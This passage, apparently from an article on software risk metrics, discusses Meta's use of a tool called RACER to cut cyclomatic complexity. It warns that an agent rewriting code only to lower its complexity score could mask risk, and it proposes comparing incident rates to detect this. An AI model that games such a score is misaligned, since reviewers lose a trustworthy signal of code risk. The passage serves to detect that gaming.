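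Meta already uses RACER to reduce cyclomatic complexity in large numbers of files. Making code easier to maintain is a legitimate aim, but this could weaken any link between complexity and risk, because low-scoring code would then include code that an agent had rewritten to lower its score. Adams and colleagues do not report whether the rewritten code causes fewer incidents.

A team could check for this problem by recording every change's first and last scores. It could then compare changes that started below the threshold with changes that authors reworked to get below it. If the reworked changes cause more incidents at the same final score, the reworking has lowered the score more than the risk.
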